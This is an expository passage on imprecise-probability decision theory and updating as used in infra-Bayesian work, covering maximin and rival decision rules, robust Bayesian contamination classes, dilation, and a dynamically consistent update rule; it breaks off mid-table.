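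Walley accepted the combination rule only with further assumptions about how the sources are related. Smets replied in *Practical Uses of Belief Functions* (1999) that critics who start from sets of probabilities miss the point, because nobody justifies Dempster's conditioning in those terms. Fagin and Halpern had already taken a partly similar view in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs* (1990), where they found the rule more appropriate for belief functions that represent evidence than for those that generalise probability. Smets's reply defends the rule as a way to weigh evidence, but gives no reason to apply it to a credal set.

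### Capacities in infra-Bayesian work

Infra-Bayesian theory does not use capacities to define its hypotheses. An infradistribution assigns values to functions, and its values for events need not determine its values for other functions. For example, the coin infradistribution h(f) = min(2f(heads), 1) assigns 1 to a bet on heads and 0 to a bet on tails, as certainty of heads does, but it assigns 1 to a sure payoff of 1/2, while certainty of heads assigns 1/2. The "belief functions" of the early infra-Bayesian posts are unrelated to Dempster and Shafer's.

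On finite spaces, the average of minima still translates directly into infra-Bayesian terms. Each minimum is the gamble's value under a sharp infradistribution, so every Dempster–Shafer belief function corresponds to a classical mixture of sharp infradistributions, with the masses as weights. For example, the three-corner set is a mixture of certainty of a (weight 0.2), certainty of b (0.3), certainty of c (0.1) and complete ignorance (0.4).

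## How should an agent choose when it knows only bounds on expected reward?

Under a single probability distribution, every act has one expected reward, and the agent can choose the act with the highest. A credal set gives each act a range of expected rewards, and when the ranges overlap there is more than one reasonable way to choose. Suppose the probability p of some event lies between 0.3 and 0.8, whatever the agent does. Act A yields a reward of 1 if the event happens, act B yields 1 if it does not, and act C yields 0.45 for certain.

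| Act | Expected reward | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | p | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 − p | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

### Four rules

*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares the main rules. The **maximin rule**, which statisticians call Γ-maximin (Gamma-maximin), chooses the act with the greatest lower expectation, which here is C. The other three rules only reject acts and may leave the agent with several.

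**Interval dominance** rejects an act f if some other act g has L(g) > U(f), meaning that g's lowest possible expected reward exceeds f's highest. In the example, the greatest lower expectation is 0.45 and no act has an upper expectation below that, so all three acts remain.

**Maximality**, Walley's rule, rejects f if L(g − f) > 0 for some other act g, which means the agent would pay something to exchange f for g. This rule compares two acts under the same distribution, whereas interval dominance compares g under its worst distribution with f under its best. Maximality therefore rejects more acts. Suppose a further act D pays 1.1 if the event happens and loses 0.5 if it does not. Its expected reward ranges from −0.02 to 0.78, so interval dominance keeps it. But A is better than D by 0.5 − 0.6p, which is at least 0.02 for every p in the range, so maximality rejects D. It keeps A, B and C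 because each is better than each of the others for some values of p.

Levi's rule, **E-admissibility**, permits an act only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. A is best when p is at least 0.5, and B is best when p is at most 0.5. C is never best, since one of A and B is always worth at least 0.5. Levi's rule therefore permits A and B but forbids C, which is the act the maximin rule picks.

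The maximin choice, however, is always maximal. If f is the maximin choice and L(g − f) were positive for some other act g, superadditivity would give L(g) ≥ L(f) + L(g − f) > L(f), and f would not have the greatest lower expectation. E-admissible acts are also maximal, because each is best under at least one distribution in the set, so no other act can be better under all of them. In 2003, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues pointed out that maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all reject an act if another has a higher expected reward under every distribution in the set. If the set contains only one distribution, all three rules maximise expected reward.

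Interval dominance requires the least computation of the set-valued rules. With 100 acts, it needs 200 expectations, one lower and one upper for each act, while maximality needs 9,900 lower expectations, one for each ordered pair of acts. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a first filter, since it never removes an act that one of the stricter rules would keep.

The rules also respond differently to better information. If the agent learns that p is at least 0.6, all four rules select A alone. The three set-valued rules narrow their earlier selections, which already included A, while the maximin agent switches to A after previously rejecting it.

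### Tossing a coin between acts

If the agent tosses a fair coin and takes A on heads and B on tails, its expected reward is p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5 for every p. The toss guarantees more than C does, although A and B separately guarantee only 0.3 and 0.2.

| Rule | Choosing from A, B and C | With the coin toss added |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | C | the toss |
| Interval dominance | A, B, C | A, B, the toss |
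| Maximality | A, B, C | A, B, the toss |
| E-admissibility | A, B | A, B, the toss |

Randomising never helps an agent with a single prior, because the expected reward of a random choice is an average of the acts' expected rewards and can't exceed the largest of them. It can help under maximin, since A does worst at p = 0.3 and B does worst at p = 0.8, and p can't have both values at once. No random choice among the three acts can guarantee more than the fair toss does, because at p = 0.5, A and B are worth 0.5 each and C is worth less.

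Troffaes uses such a mixture to question maximality. In his example, the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7, and the maximin choice is a sure payment of 2.35. Choosing at random between two other gambles, with probabilities of 1/5 and 4/5, gives an expected 2.4 whichever way the coin lands. If the agent must pick a single gamble, maximality permits the sure payment, but E-admissibility rejects it even then.

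If the agent can mix its acts freely and the set of distributions is closed, maximality and E-admissibility agree. Schervish and colleagues show that they can differ if the set is not closed. For example, suppose p can be any value above 0.5 and up to 0.8, and the agent chooses a stake t from 0 to 0.3 with expected reward 2t(p − 0.5) − t². A stake of 0 is not E-admissible, because for every p the stake t = p − 0.5 has a positive expected reward. But it is maximal, because any positive stake t loses on average when p is below 0.5 + t/2, so no stake or mixture of stakes is better than 0 for every p.

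The coin toss helps only if p does not respond to the result. If p could be 0.3 whenever the coin selects A and 0.8 whenever it selects B, the toss would guarantee only 0.25. Kosoy observes that a theory without random choices can include a theory with them as a special case, if each way of randomising counts as a separate act. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* takes this approach and makes the random device part of the environment, which allows for a device that is biased or that the environment can influence. Timing is also a problem, because once the coin has selected A, the agent would rather have C.

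### The axioms behind maximin

The best-known argument for maximin is the theorem that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989. In their framework, an act assigns to each state a lottery with known probabilities. To mix two acts is to mix their lotteries separately in each state. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state. The theorem has six axioms:

- **Weak order.** The person can compare any two acts, and her comparisons are transitive.
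- **Certainty independence.** She prefers f to g exactly when she prefers a mixture of f with a constant act to the same mixture of g with that constant act.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers f to g and g to h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture of them is worse.
- **Monotonicity.** If f gives a lottery at least as good as g's in every state, then f is at least as good as g.
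- **Uncertainty aversion.** If f and g are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- **Non-degeneracy.** She is not indifferent between all acts.

The first five conditions hold if and only if the agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed convex set of distributions. The sixth condition makes the set unique.

Certainty independence weakens the independence axiom to allow for hedging, and uncertainty aversion is the axiom that hedging never hurts. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that a person can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary one, so mixing with a constant act is less likely to reverse her preference.

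The proof derives the three axioms of coherence from these axioms. Among constant acts, certainty independence is the ordinary independence axiom, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a utility function. Every act f is as good as some constant act, whose utility we call I(f). By monotonicity, I(f) depends only on the utility that f gives in each state, so I is a function on gambles whose payoffs are utilities.

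Mixing a gamble with a constant act of utility zero scales it down, so certainty independence gives I(sf) = s I(f). Mixing with other constant acts gives I(f + c) = I(f) + c. If I(f) = I(g), uncertainty aversion makes the even mixture of f and g at least as good as either, so I(½f + ½g) ≥ ½I(f) + ½I(g). If one gamble is worth less than the other, we add a constant to it until they are equal, apply the same step, and subtract the constant's contribution. I is therefore superadditive. Since I is also never below a gamble's worst payoff, it is a coherent lower expectation, and the lower envelope theorem gives the set of distributions.

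The rule is cautious because the uncertainty-aversion axiom requires mixtures of equally good acts to be at least as good as the acts themselves. If the axiom instead required the mixtures to be no better, the same proof would lead to **maximax**, which chooses the act with the greatest upper expectation (here A). The theorem therefore shows what a cautious person with complete preferences is committed to, but it gives no reason to be cautious.

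The set in the theorem also comes from preferences rather than evidence, as does the moderate interval for Ellsberg's second urn, which the urn's description does not imply. Gilboa and Schmeidler mention another reading, in which the set contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem. The axioms then support Abraham Wald's 1950 rule for problems without a known prior, which is to minimise the greatest expected loss.

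### Forced rankings and ignored distributions

Many critics reject the first axiom. The difference in expected reward between A and C ranges from −0.15 to 0.35, and nothing in the evidence favours one end of this range, yet the maximin rule ranks C strictly above A. Kaplan thinks a person ought not to have complete preferences when evidence is this thin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, behaviourists reply that the person must choose something, and that this choice reveals what she prefers. James Joyce objects that we can't tell when a choice reveals a preference without knowing more about the person's state of mind.

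Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that rational choice under ambiguity should aim for robustness rather than try to avoid ambiguity. Which choice is robust depends on the available options, so he thinks robust choice can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. He calls ambiguity aversion a "semi-rational" response that results from insisting on those conditions. Levi's rule also depends on the available options. It permits C when the only alternative is A or the only alternative is B, but not when all three acts are available, so no pairwise ranking can reproduce it.

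A defender of maximin can accept much of this. An agent that has to act must somehow choose among the acts that the evidence leaves open, and the maximin choice is always one of the maximal acts. The agent can therefore use maximin to settle the choice without claiming that C is better than A. This defence works against Levi's rule only if the agent can randomise.

Another complaint is that maximin evaluates each act only under its worst distribution. Suppose we add 0.14 to both of A's payoffs. Its expected reward now runs from 0.44 to 0.94, and it is better than C whenever p is above 0.31. Maximin still chooses C, because A's lowest expected reward is 0.01 below C's.

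The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule in 1951. It scores an act by

t × (lowest expected reward) + (1 − t) × (highest expected reward),

where t is a fixed degree of pessimism. Even with t = 0.9, the improved A scores 0.49 and is better than C. But this rule ignores everything between the two extremes. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains, Hurwicz was less interested in this particular formula than in the whole class of rules that look only at best and worst cases.

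The effect of maximin's pessimism depends on the credal set. Suppose a person can work on a long project or spend the day saying goodbye to her friends. If a meteor is about to strike, the project is worth 0 and the goodbyes are worth 0.05. Otherwise, the project is worth 1 and the goodbyes are worth 0.5. If her credal set allows any probability of a strike from 0 to 1, she says goodbye under maximin. If it allows at most 1%, she works on the project, because its worst-case expected value is 0.99 and that of the goodbyes is about 0.50.

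Infra-Bayesians answer the charge of pessimism partly by pointing out that their agents usually hold an ordinary prior over several hypotheses and apply the worst case only within each one. If the person gives weight 0.9 to the 1% limit and 0.1 to the hypothesis that leaves the probability open, the project is worth 0.891 and the goodbyes about 0.451. This answer works, but only if the agent has a hypothesis that sets such a limit and gives it enough weight.

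### Can maximin stand in for the other rules?

Infra-Bayesian theory adopts maximin, which maximises the lowest expected reward or, equivalently, minimises the greatest expected loss. Kosoy notes that this has the same mathematical structure as a zero-sum game, but the opponent only represents caution about unquantified uncertainty. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* gives three reasons for using maximin: worst-case guarantees are valuable in AI alignment, natural classes of hypotheses are learnable under it, and other decision rules can be reduced to it.

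The argument for the last claim concerns Hurwicz's rule. Let a* be the act that his rule selects for a credal set K, and let q be the distribution in K under which a* does best. Replace every member p of K with the average tp + (1 − t)q. For any act f, the lower expectation over the new set is

t × (lowest expected reward of f over K) + (1 − t) × (expected reward of f under q).

This is never more than f's Hurwicz score, and for a* the two are equal. So a* is a maximin choice for the new set, and every maximin choice for the new set has the highest Hurwicz score for the old set.

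With t = 0.4, the Hurwicz scores of A, B and C are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45. Hurwicz's rule selects A, which does best at p = 0.8, so the new set runs from 0.6 to 0.8, and maximin on this set also selects A. But if A becomes unavailable, Hurwicz's rule selects B, while maximin on the new set selects C, because B's minimum expected reward there is only 0.2. Reproducing the choice of B would require another set, from 0.3 to 0.5. The set therefore depends on the payoffs and the available acts, and we have to find Hurwicz's choice before we can construct it.

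This dependence matters less for an agent that chooses a policy only once, from a fixed collection and with a fixed utility function. If the utility function is also simple and t is not too small, a prior that favours simple hypotheses still favours them after the change. If the utility function is complicated, the new prior can be heavily biased towards it.

The construction does not cover every rule. Maximality and E-admissibility return sets of acts, so the construction has no single choice to reproduce. Savage's minimax regret rule picks the act whose greatest shortfall from the best available act is smallest. In the example, an agent following it would choose A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, rather than toss a fair coin.

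The fact that one rule can reproduce another's choice is also weak evidence that it is more fundamental. When the agent can randomise, some single distribution makes the maximin choice optimal. Here it is p = 0.5, where no act is better than the fair coin toss. By that standard we could reduce maximin to ordinary expected value, but this distribution doesn't explain why the agent should toss a coin, because A and B are just as good at p = 0.5.

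The learning argument does not single out maximin either. Hurwicz's rule, which includes maximin as a special case, allows agents to learn the same kind of hypothesis classes, while a rule that adds the worst-case values of two different rewards does not in general. It is an open problem whether any rule outside Hurwicz's family is learnable, apart from rules that treat a larger credal set as at least as good as a smaller one.

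## What happens when every prior in the set is updated by Bayes' rule?

The most direct way to update a credal set on new information is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it and keep all the results. Statisticians have long done this to check how much a conclusion depends on the prior, and Walley's theory derives the same method from betting prices. The results are usually sensible, but in some cases every possible observation makes the agent less certain.

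### One inference under many priors

Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* describes robust Bayesian analysis as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs, usually the prior. A statistician who can't defend one exact prior runs the same inference under every prior in some class and reports the range of answers. If the range is small, the conclusion is robust.

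A common choice is the **contamination class**. It mixes a fraction 1 − e of a reference prior p₀ with a fraction e of any distribution q whatever:

p = (1 − e)p₀ + eq.

*Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* describes e as the assessed amount of error in the reference prior.

Suppose there are two hypotheses, and a test comes out positive with probability 0.8 under the first and 0.4 under the second. The reference prior gives each hypothesis probability 0.5, and e = 0.2. The first hypothesis then has a prior probability of 0.4 + 0.2q, where q is the probability that the contamination gives it.

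| Contamination | Prior probability of the first hypothesis | After a positive test | After a negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| all on the second hypothesis | 0.4 | 0.571 | 0.182 |
| same as the reference prior | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.25 |
| all on the first hypothesis | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.333 |

A positive test doubles the odds of the first hypothesis under every prior, so the range moves from [0.4, 0.6] to [0.571, 0.75]. After five independent positive tests, it is [0.955, 0.980]. If e were 1, the class would contain every prior, and no number of tests would narrow the range.

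The contamination's share of the mixture also changes with the evidence. The share grows from 0.2 to 0.25 if all of the contamination is on the first hypothesis, which made the positive test more probable than the reference prior did. With many hypotheses, the share can grow much more. It rises to about 0.71 if q puts all its probability on one hypothesis that made the data ten times as probable as the reference prior did. Statisticians therefore often restrict q, for example to symmetric distributions with a single peak.

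*Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) studies the posterior range and also a way of selecting one good prior from the class after seeing the data. The rule selects the prior under which the data were most probable. In the example this is the prior of 0.6, so the posterior probability is 0.75, the end of the range most favourable to the first hypothesis. This method uses the data twice, first to select the prior and then to update it.

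Berger aims to protect a Bayesian conclusion against a badly chosen prior. In Huber's robust statistics, the contamination represents errors in the assumed distribution of the data rather than in the prior, although in 1973 he also considered the range of posterior probabilities under a contaminated prior.

### Sensitivity test or belief?

Neither purpose requires anyone to believe the whole set. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) follow Levi's terminology. They call probabilities imprecise when the analyst has not finished specifying one ideal prior (the sensitivity analysis reading of a set), and indeterminate when the set is itself the belief (the committee reading).

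The two readings use the same calculation but call for different responses to a wide range. Suppose a treatment is worthwhile only if the first hypothesis has a probability of at least 0.6. After one positive test the range includes 0.6, so the treatment is worthwhile under some priors but not others. An analyst testing sensitivity can think harder about the prior. Someone whose belief is the set itself has nothing left to specify and needs a decision rule, such as maximin, to choose.

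Advocates of credal sets often claim that sets give more robust conclusions than a single prior. Cattaneo (2013) doubts this in *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods*. In his example, six of seven trials have succeeded, and someone must choose a side of a bet that wins 1 if the next trial succeeds and loses 4 if it fails. Betting on success is favourable if the probability of success exceeds 0.8. Bayes' and Jeffreys' priors, both standard when there is almost no prior information, give probabilities of 0.778 and 0.8125, so they lead to opposite choices.

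A popular set of priors gives the range from 6/(7 + s) to (6 + s)/(7 + s), where the analyst chooses s, usually 1 or 2. With s = 1 the range is [0.75, 0.875]. The lower expectation is −0.25 for betting on success and −0.375 for betting on failure, so the maximin choice is to bet on success. With s = 2 the lower expectations are −0.67 and −0.44, so the maximin choice is to bet on failure. The person no longer has to pick a single prior, but she has to pick the set, and here the decision depends just as much on that choice. Maximality permits both bets for either value of s, which correctly reflects the disagreement, but she still has to choose between them.

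### The generalised Bayes rule

Walley's theory reaches the same update through bets that are void unless some event B occurs. As Miranda explains, the conditional lower prevision L(f | B) is the highest price a person will now pay for f on those terms. If she buys at price μ, she gains f − μ when B occurs and nothing otherwise. Write I_B for the gamble that pays 1 if B occurs and 0 if it does not. When B has positive lower probability, the **generalised Bayes rule** says that L(f | B) is the one number μ for which

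L(I_B(f − μ)) = 0.

For any distribution p that gives B positive probability, the expected value of I_B(f − μ) is p(B)(E_p[f | B] − μ). This is positive for every p in the credal set if μ is below every conditional expectation E_p[f | B], and negative for at least one p if μ is above any of them. The solution is therefore the lowest conditional expectation, which we get by updating every member of the set and taking the minimum. For a bet on the first hypothesis after a positive test, the worst prior is 0.4, and the equation becomes 0.32(1 − μ) − 0.24μ = 0, which gives μ = 0.571 again.

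Updating every prior and taking the lowest resulting probability can give a different answer from dividing one lower probability by another. In Miranda's example of a race between horses a, b and c, the lower probabilities of winning are 0.1 for a, 0.25 for b, 0.3 for c, 0.4 for "a or b", 0.6 for "a or c" and 0.7 for "b or c". If c drops out, dividing 0.1 by 0.4 would put horse a's lower probability at 0.25. The correct value is 0.2, because the prior least favorable to a assigns 0.1 to a and 0.4 to b, and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2.

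The rule does not determine a unique price when B has lower probability zero. At least with finitely many states, some member of the set then gives B probability zero, so the void bet has an expected value of zero under that member whatever μ is. Every sufficiently low μ therefore solves the equation. Natural extension gives the most cautious coherent price, which is the worst payoff of f within B, as if the person knew only that B had occurred. Another method, called **regular extension**, discards the members that gave B probability zero and updates the rest, provided that some are left.

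Regular extension can still produce a jump. Cattaneo shows this with a number X that is 1, 2 or 3. Suppose the person's only judgement is a lower expectation for X, and she then learns that X is not 2.

- If her lower expectation was 1.99, her set includes a distribution that gives 2 a probability of 0.99 and 1 a probability of 0.01. Updating it makes X = 1 certain, so her new lower expectation is 1.
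- If it was 2.01, every distribution in her set makes 3 more probable than 1 by at least 0.01. The new lower expectation is 2.01.

A change of 0.02 in the original judgement moves the updated price by more than 1. With a single prior, the posterior can also be very sensitive to changes in the prior when the evidence had a tiny prior probability, but it varies continuously with the prior as long as that probability is positive.

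### Two coins

Updating a set of priors can give strange results even when every prior assigns the evidence a probability of exactly 1/2. Let X be a fair coin and Y an independent coin that lands heads with unknown probability θ, anywhere from 0 to 1. Someone tosses both coins and tells the agent only whether they match.

The coins match if both land heads, with probability θ/2, or both land tails, with probability (1 − θ)/2, so they match with probability 1/2 whatever θ is. By Bayes' rule, the probability that X landed heads is θ if the coins match and 1 − θ if they differ. Since θ can be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of heads on X goes from 1/2 to the whole interval [0, 1], whether the agent learns that the coins match or that they differ. This is an example of **dilation**, in which every possible result of an observation widens the range of probabilities for the same event.

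The extreme interval comes from total ignorance about Y. If θ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the range for X becomes [0.4, 0.6]. A $100 bet on heads was worth exactly $50 before the report, but afterward it has a buying price of $40 and a selling price of $60.

Hearing that the coins match is evidence for heads on X if θ is above 1/2 and evidence against it if θ is below 1/2. Wasserman and Seidenfeld, reviewing results from their 1993 paper, show that strict dilation (a widening at both ends) always involves priors that differ in this way. Each answer is evidence against the event under the priors that give the event its lowest updated probability, and evidence for it under those that give the highest. The medical-style test above does not dilate the first hypothesis, because a positive result favours that hypothesis under every prior in the class. The range therefore moves up after a positive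 test and down after a negative one.

Contamination classes are nevertheless prone to dilation. Take two fair, independent coins as the reference distribution and contaminate their joint distribution with e = 0.2. The first coin lands heads with probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If the second lands heads, the range for the first widens to [1/3, 2/3], because the contamination may be entirely on "tails, heads" or entirely on "heads, heads". By symmetry, the range is the same if the second lands tails. Any positive e has this effect when the events are independent under the reference distribution.

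Avoiding dilation altogether would mean giving up nearly all sets of priors. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that if an event's probability is imprecise, with bounds strictly between 0 and 1, then one can always add suitable independent events of known probability, including a fair coin flip, and construct an event that the coin flip dilates.

### Is dilation a defect?

The philosopher Roger White thinks it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument uses the reflection principle, which requires present beliefs to match the beliefs one expects to have after learning more. The agent knows that her probability for heads on X will be [0, 1] whichever report she hears. By reflection, it should already be [0, 1], even though X is a fair coin.

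Wasserman and Seidenfeld express a related complaint in terms of bets. If a person would refuse a gamble by some fixed margin after every possible observation, it seems she should refuse it now. The agent with the two coins violates this principle because she will pay $45 for a $100 bet on heads before the report but refuse that price after either report. Wasserman finds such violations unacceptable. Walley does not count them as incoherent, but he does condemn the reverse case, in which a person would accept a gamble by a fixed margin after every observation but refuses it now. With a single distribution and finitely many possible observations, neither case can arise, because the present expected value is an average of the later ones. With a credal set, the worst distribution can change with the report. Here θ = 0 is worst for heads if the coins match, and θ = 1 is worst if they differ.

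The statistician Constantinos Goutis replied to Wasserman and Seidenfeld that the observation only reveals uncertainty that was already there. Before the observation, heads on X had a precise probability, but "heads on X and the coins match" had a probability of θ/2, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Wasserman and Seidenfeld accepted the point and called dilation a diagnostic for indeterminacy hidden in the joint distribution.

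James Joyce, Brett Topey, and Seamus Bradley with Katie Steele answer the reflection argument by looking at the whole set. The interval for heads is the same after either report, but the sets differ. The member with θ = 0.9 gives heads a probability of 0.9 after a match and 0.1 after a mismatch. These average to 1/2, so this member satisfies reflection, as does every other member.

This reply is convincing about belief. Leaving the probability of heads at 1/2 after a match would be correct only if θ were 1/2, and the agent has no grounds to assume that. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum add that learning whether two things match is unintuitive even with precise probabilities. Someone who knows that θ is 0.9 must also raise her probability that a fair coin landed heads to 0.9 after a match. Dilation does count against using the width of an interval to measure how little evidence a person has,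 since the interval widens when she hears the report, even though she now has more evidence.

It is less clear how often dilation matters in practice. Michael Lavine found it in predictions from an exponential distribution with standard classes of priors. In 1994 Wasserman and Seidenfeld had no measure of its frequency, and they advised robust Bayesians neither to worry about it nor to dismiss it. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) finds that dilation persists asymptotically in certain robust Bayesian models, so more data do not always remove it. Earlier work contrasted dilation with the theorems Bayesians use to show that different priors eventually lead to the same opinions. Stewart and Nielsen question this contrast in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*. Those theorems concern the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. This difference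 does not grow in the coin example, because the distributions with θ = 0 and θ = 1 already disagree completely about Y before the report. Afterwards they also disagree completely about X.

A more serious difficulty is that free information can lead the agent to a worse choice, as she values it beforehand. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that for an agent with a single prior, free information never lowers the expected value of the best decision. Suppose the agent with the two coins can buy the $100 bet on heads for $45. If she decides before the report, she buys it and expects to gain $5. If she hears the report first, the bet's lower expectation is zero, so under maximin she refuses it and gains nothing. By her present valuation the free report costs her $5, and she would pay almost that much to avoid hearing it. Kurt Weichselberger and Sigrid Pöhlmann, who encountered dilation in work on expert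 systems, accepted this consequence and suggested not gathering the information. Bradley and Steele think that part of Good's result survives for sets of probabilities. The loss in this example arises because the agent abandons her plan once she hears the report. If she could commit beforehand to buying the bet after either answer, she would lose nothing by listening.

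## How can an agent stick to its plan after an observation?

The agent with the two coins planned to buy a bet but refused it after hearing the report, and so lost $5 by her own earlier valuation. An agent is **dynamically consistent** if, whenever two plans differ only in what they prescribe after some observation, she ranks them the same way before and after making that observation. An agent who updates every prior by Bayes' rule and then applies maximin is not always dynamically consistent. Infra-Bayesian theory restores consistency by changing the update rule.

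### A reversal in the three-colour urn

In Ellsberg's second urn, 30 of the 90 balls are red and the others are blue or yellow. Let q be the probability of drawing blue, anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so that yellow has probability 2/3 − q. Suppose a ball is drawn and an agent receives $1 if it is yellow. If it is not yellow, she learns this and may then bet on red or blue, winning $1 if she is right.

Before the draw, a plan to bet on red is equivalent to a bet on "red or yellow", with lower expectation 1/3, and a plan to bet on blue is equivalent to a bet on "blue or yellow", with lower expectation 2/3. She therefore plans to bet on blue.

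She then learns that the ball is not yellow. After she updates every prior, the probability of red lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of blue between 0 and 2/3. The bet on red now has a lower expectation of 1/3 and the bet on blue has 0, so she bets on red. By her original valuation, she has switched from a plan worth 2/3 to one worth 1/3. The original plan paid on both blue and yellow, so a low probability of one was offset by a high probability of the other. Once yellow is ruled out, she evaluates the bet on blue at its worst case, q = 0, and no longer counts the payment on yellow that would have made up for it.

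*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) shows that other update rules have the same difficulty, using a pair of problems like this one. In the second problem, yellow pays nothing instead of $1. A plan to bet on red is then worth 1/3 and a plan to bet on blue is worth 0, so the agent plans to bet on red. After she learns that the ball is not yellow, both problems offer the same bets on the same outcomes. If her update rule depends only on what can still happen, she must choose the same bet in both problems, so she must break one of her two plans.

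Economists call ignoring branches that did not occur **consequentialism**. *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (Hill, 2018) reports that critics have used its conflict with dynamic consistency to argue against the whole literature on ambiguity.

### Carrying the excluded branch forward

The infra-Bayesian update gives up consequentialism. For each distribution in the set, it records what the agent would have expected to receive in the branch that the observation excludes. The result is an a-measure, a measure with a constant added. If yellow pays 1, the distribution that gives blue probability q becomes a measure with mass 1/3 on red and q on blue, plus an offset of 2/3 − q. The two bets then have the values

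red: 1/3 + (2/3 − q) = 1 − q, which is at least 1/3;

blue: q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3.

The agent still prefers blue, as she planned.

In general, let E be the event that the agent observes, and let g be the payoff her plan gives her outside E. The first step, as Aryal and colleagues write it, changes each a-measure as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμ restricted to E, b + λ × the part of E_μ[g] that comes from outside E).

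This step does not rescale the restricted measures. Bayes' rule would divide each by its own total mass, so a distribution that made the observation improbable would count as much as one that made it nearly certain.

The second step rescales the whole set at once. Write h(f; g) for the value, before the observation, of a plan that pays f in E and g outside it. The updated value of f is

h(f | E) = [h(f; g) − h(0; g)] / [h(1; g) − h(0; g)].

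This gives a guaranteed payoff of 0 the value 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 the value 1, as the definition of an infradistribution requires. In the urn example where yellow pays 1, h(0; g) is 0 and h(1; g) is 1, so the second step changes nothing.

Because h(0; g) and h(1; g) do not depend on f, the updated values rank continuations exactly as h(f; g) ranked the complete plans before the observation, which makes the update dynamically consistent. The formula fails only if h(1; g) equals h(0; g). In that case every continuation with payoffs between 0 and 1 already had the same value, so the agent has no preference among them to preserve.

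With a single distribution p, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. In that case, h(f; g) is p(E) E_p[f | E] plus the expected payoff from outside E. The second term cancels in both the numerator and the denominator, which leaves E_p[f | E]. With several distributions, the term can't cancel because it varies from one distribution to another.

The agent with the two coins can stick to her plan by the same calculation. Suppose she plans to pay $45 for the $100 bet on heads after either report, and she hears that the coins match. If the second coin lands heads with probability θ, buying the bet contributes (100θ − 45)/2 in the branch she is in, and the purchase she planned for the excluded branch contributes (100(1 − θ) − 45)/2. The sum is $5 for every θ. If she refuses, only the second term remains, and it can be as low as −$22.50, so she buys.

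### A precedent from 1993

Economists had this way of updating long before infra-Bayesianism. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) defined a family of update rules, which *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) explains clearly. Each rule uses a chosen act g to fill in the outcomes outside the observed event E. Given E, the agent prefers one act to another exactly when she originally preferred the first to the second with both replaced by g outside E. This is the ranking by h(f; g).

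Kosoy has acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler's paper already contained the correct rule. They stated it as an ordering of acts, without a-measures or concave functionals, but she considers the result equivalent. In her view, the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is the combination of imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory, and the consequences and extensions of that combination. She has also doubted that the theory's guarantees ever needed a good update rule, and thinks good learning algorithms matter more in practice.

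Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured a different version from the infra-Bayesian one. Theirs assigns the best possible prize to the event that the observation rules out, so the agent treats the observation as a disappointment, which suits a pessimist. For a credal set that is the core of a 2-monotone capacity, such as the urn's, this is equivalent to Dempster's rule and to **maximum-likelihood updating**, which applies Bayes' rule only to the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability. In the urn, this leaves only q = 2/3.

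The table compares the rules after the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. Each cell gives the value of betting on red, then the value of betting on blue.

| Payoff on yellow | Plans before the draw | Every prior updated | Maximum likelihood | Infra-Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1, 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |

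Maximum likelihood keeps the plan when yellow pays 1, because yellow then actually pays the best prize, but it reverses the plan when yellow pays 0. Only the infra-Bayesian column matches the agent's pre-draw ranking of the bets in every row, because its filling is the payoff her own plan would have earned.

An axiom that Pires uses to characterise the rule of updating every prior shows why the rule fails here. Suppose that, given E, a person is indifferent between f and a sure payment y. The axiom requires that before the observation she is also indifferent between y and an act that pays f in E and y outside it. The rule therefore values each bet as if the bet paid that same value outside E. It values the bet on red as if yellow paid 1/3, and the bet on blue as if yellow paid 0, but any two plans for this problem have the same payoff on yellow. Pires still thinks the rule suits a cautious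 person, who would not discard a prior unless she was sure it was wrong.

### What the agent has to remember

The infra-Bayesian rule requires an agent to know what she would have done in circumstances that did not arise. Diffractor and Vanessa show this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin landed and then says "heads" or "tails". She does not know which of two environments she is in. In the first, she earns 1 if she names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, if the coin landed tails, she earns 0.5 whatever she says, and if it landed heads, she earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

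Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave heads a probability of 1/2, so updating them by Bayes' rule leaves her with no reason to prefer either answer, because each could earn 1 or 0. The offsets give her a reason to prefer one, but which one depends on her plan for tails.

| Planned answer after tails | Offset in each environment | Worst case of "heads" now | Worst case of "tails" now |
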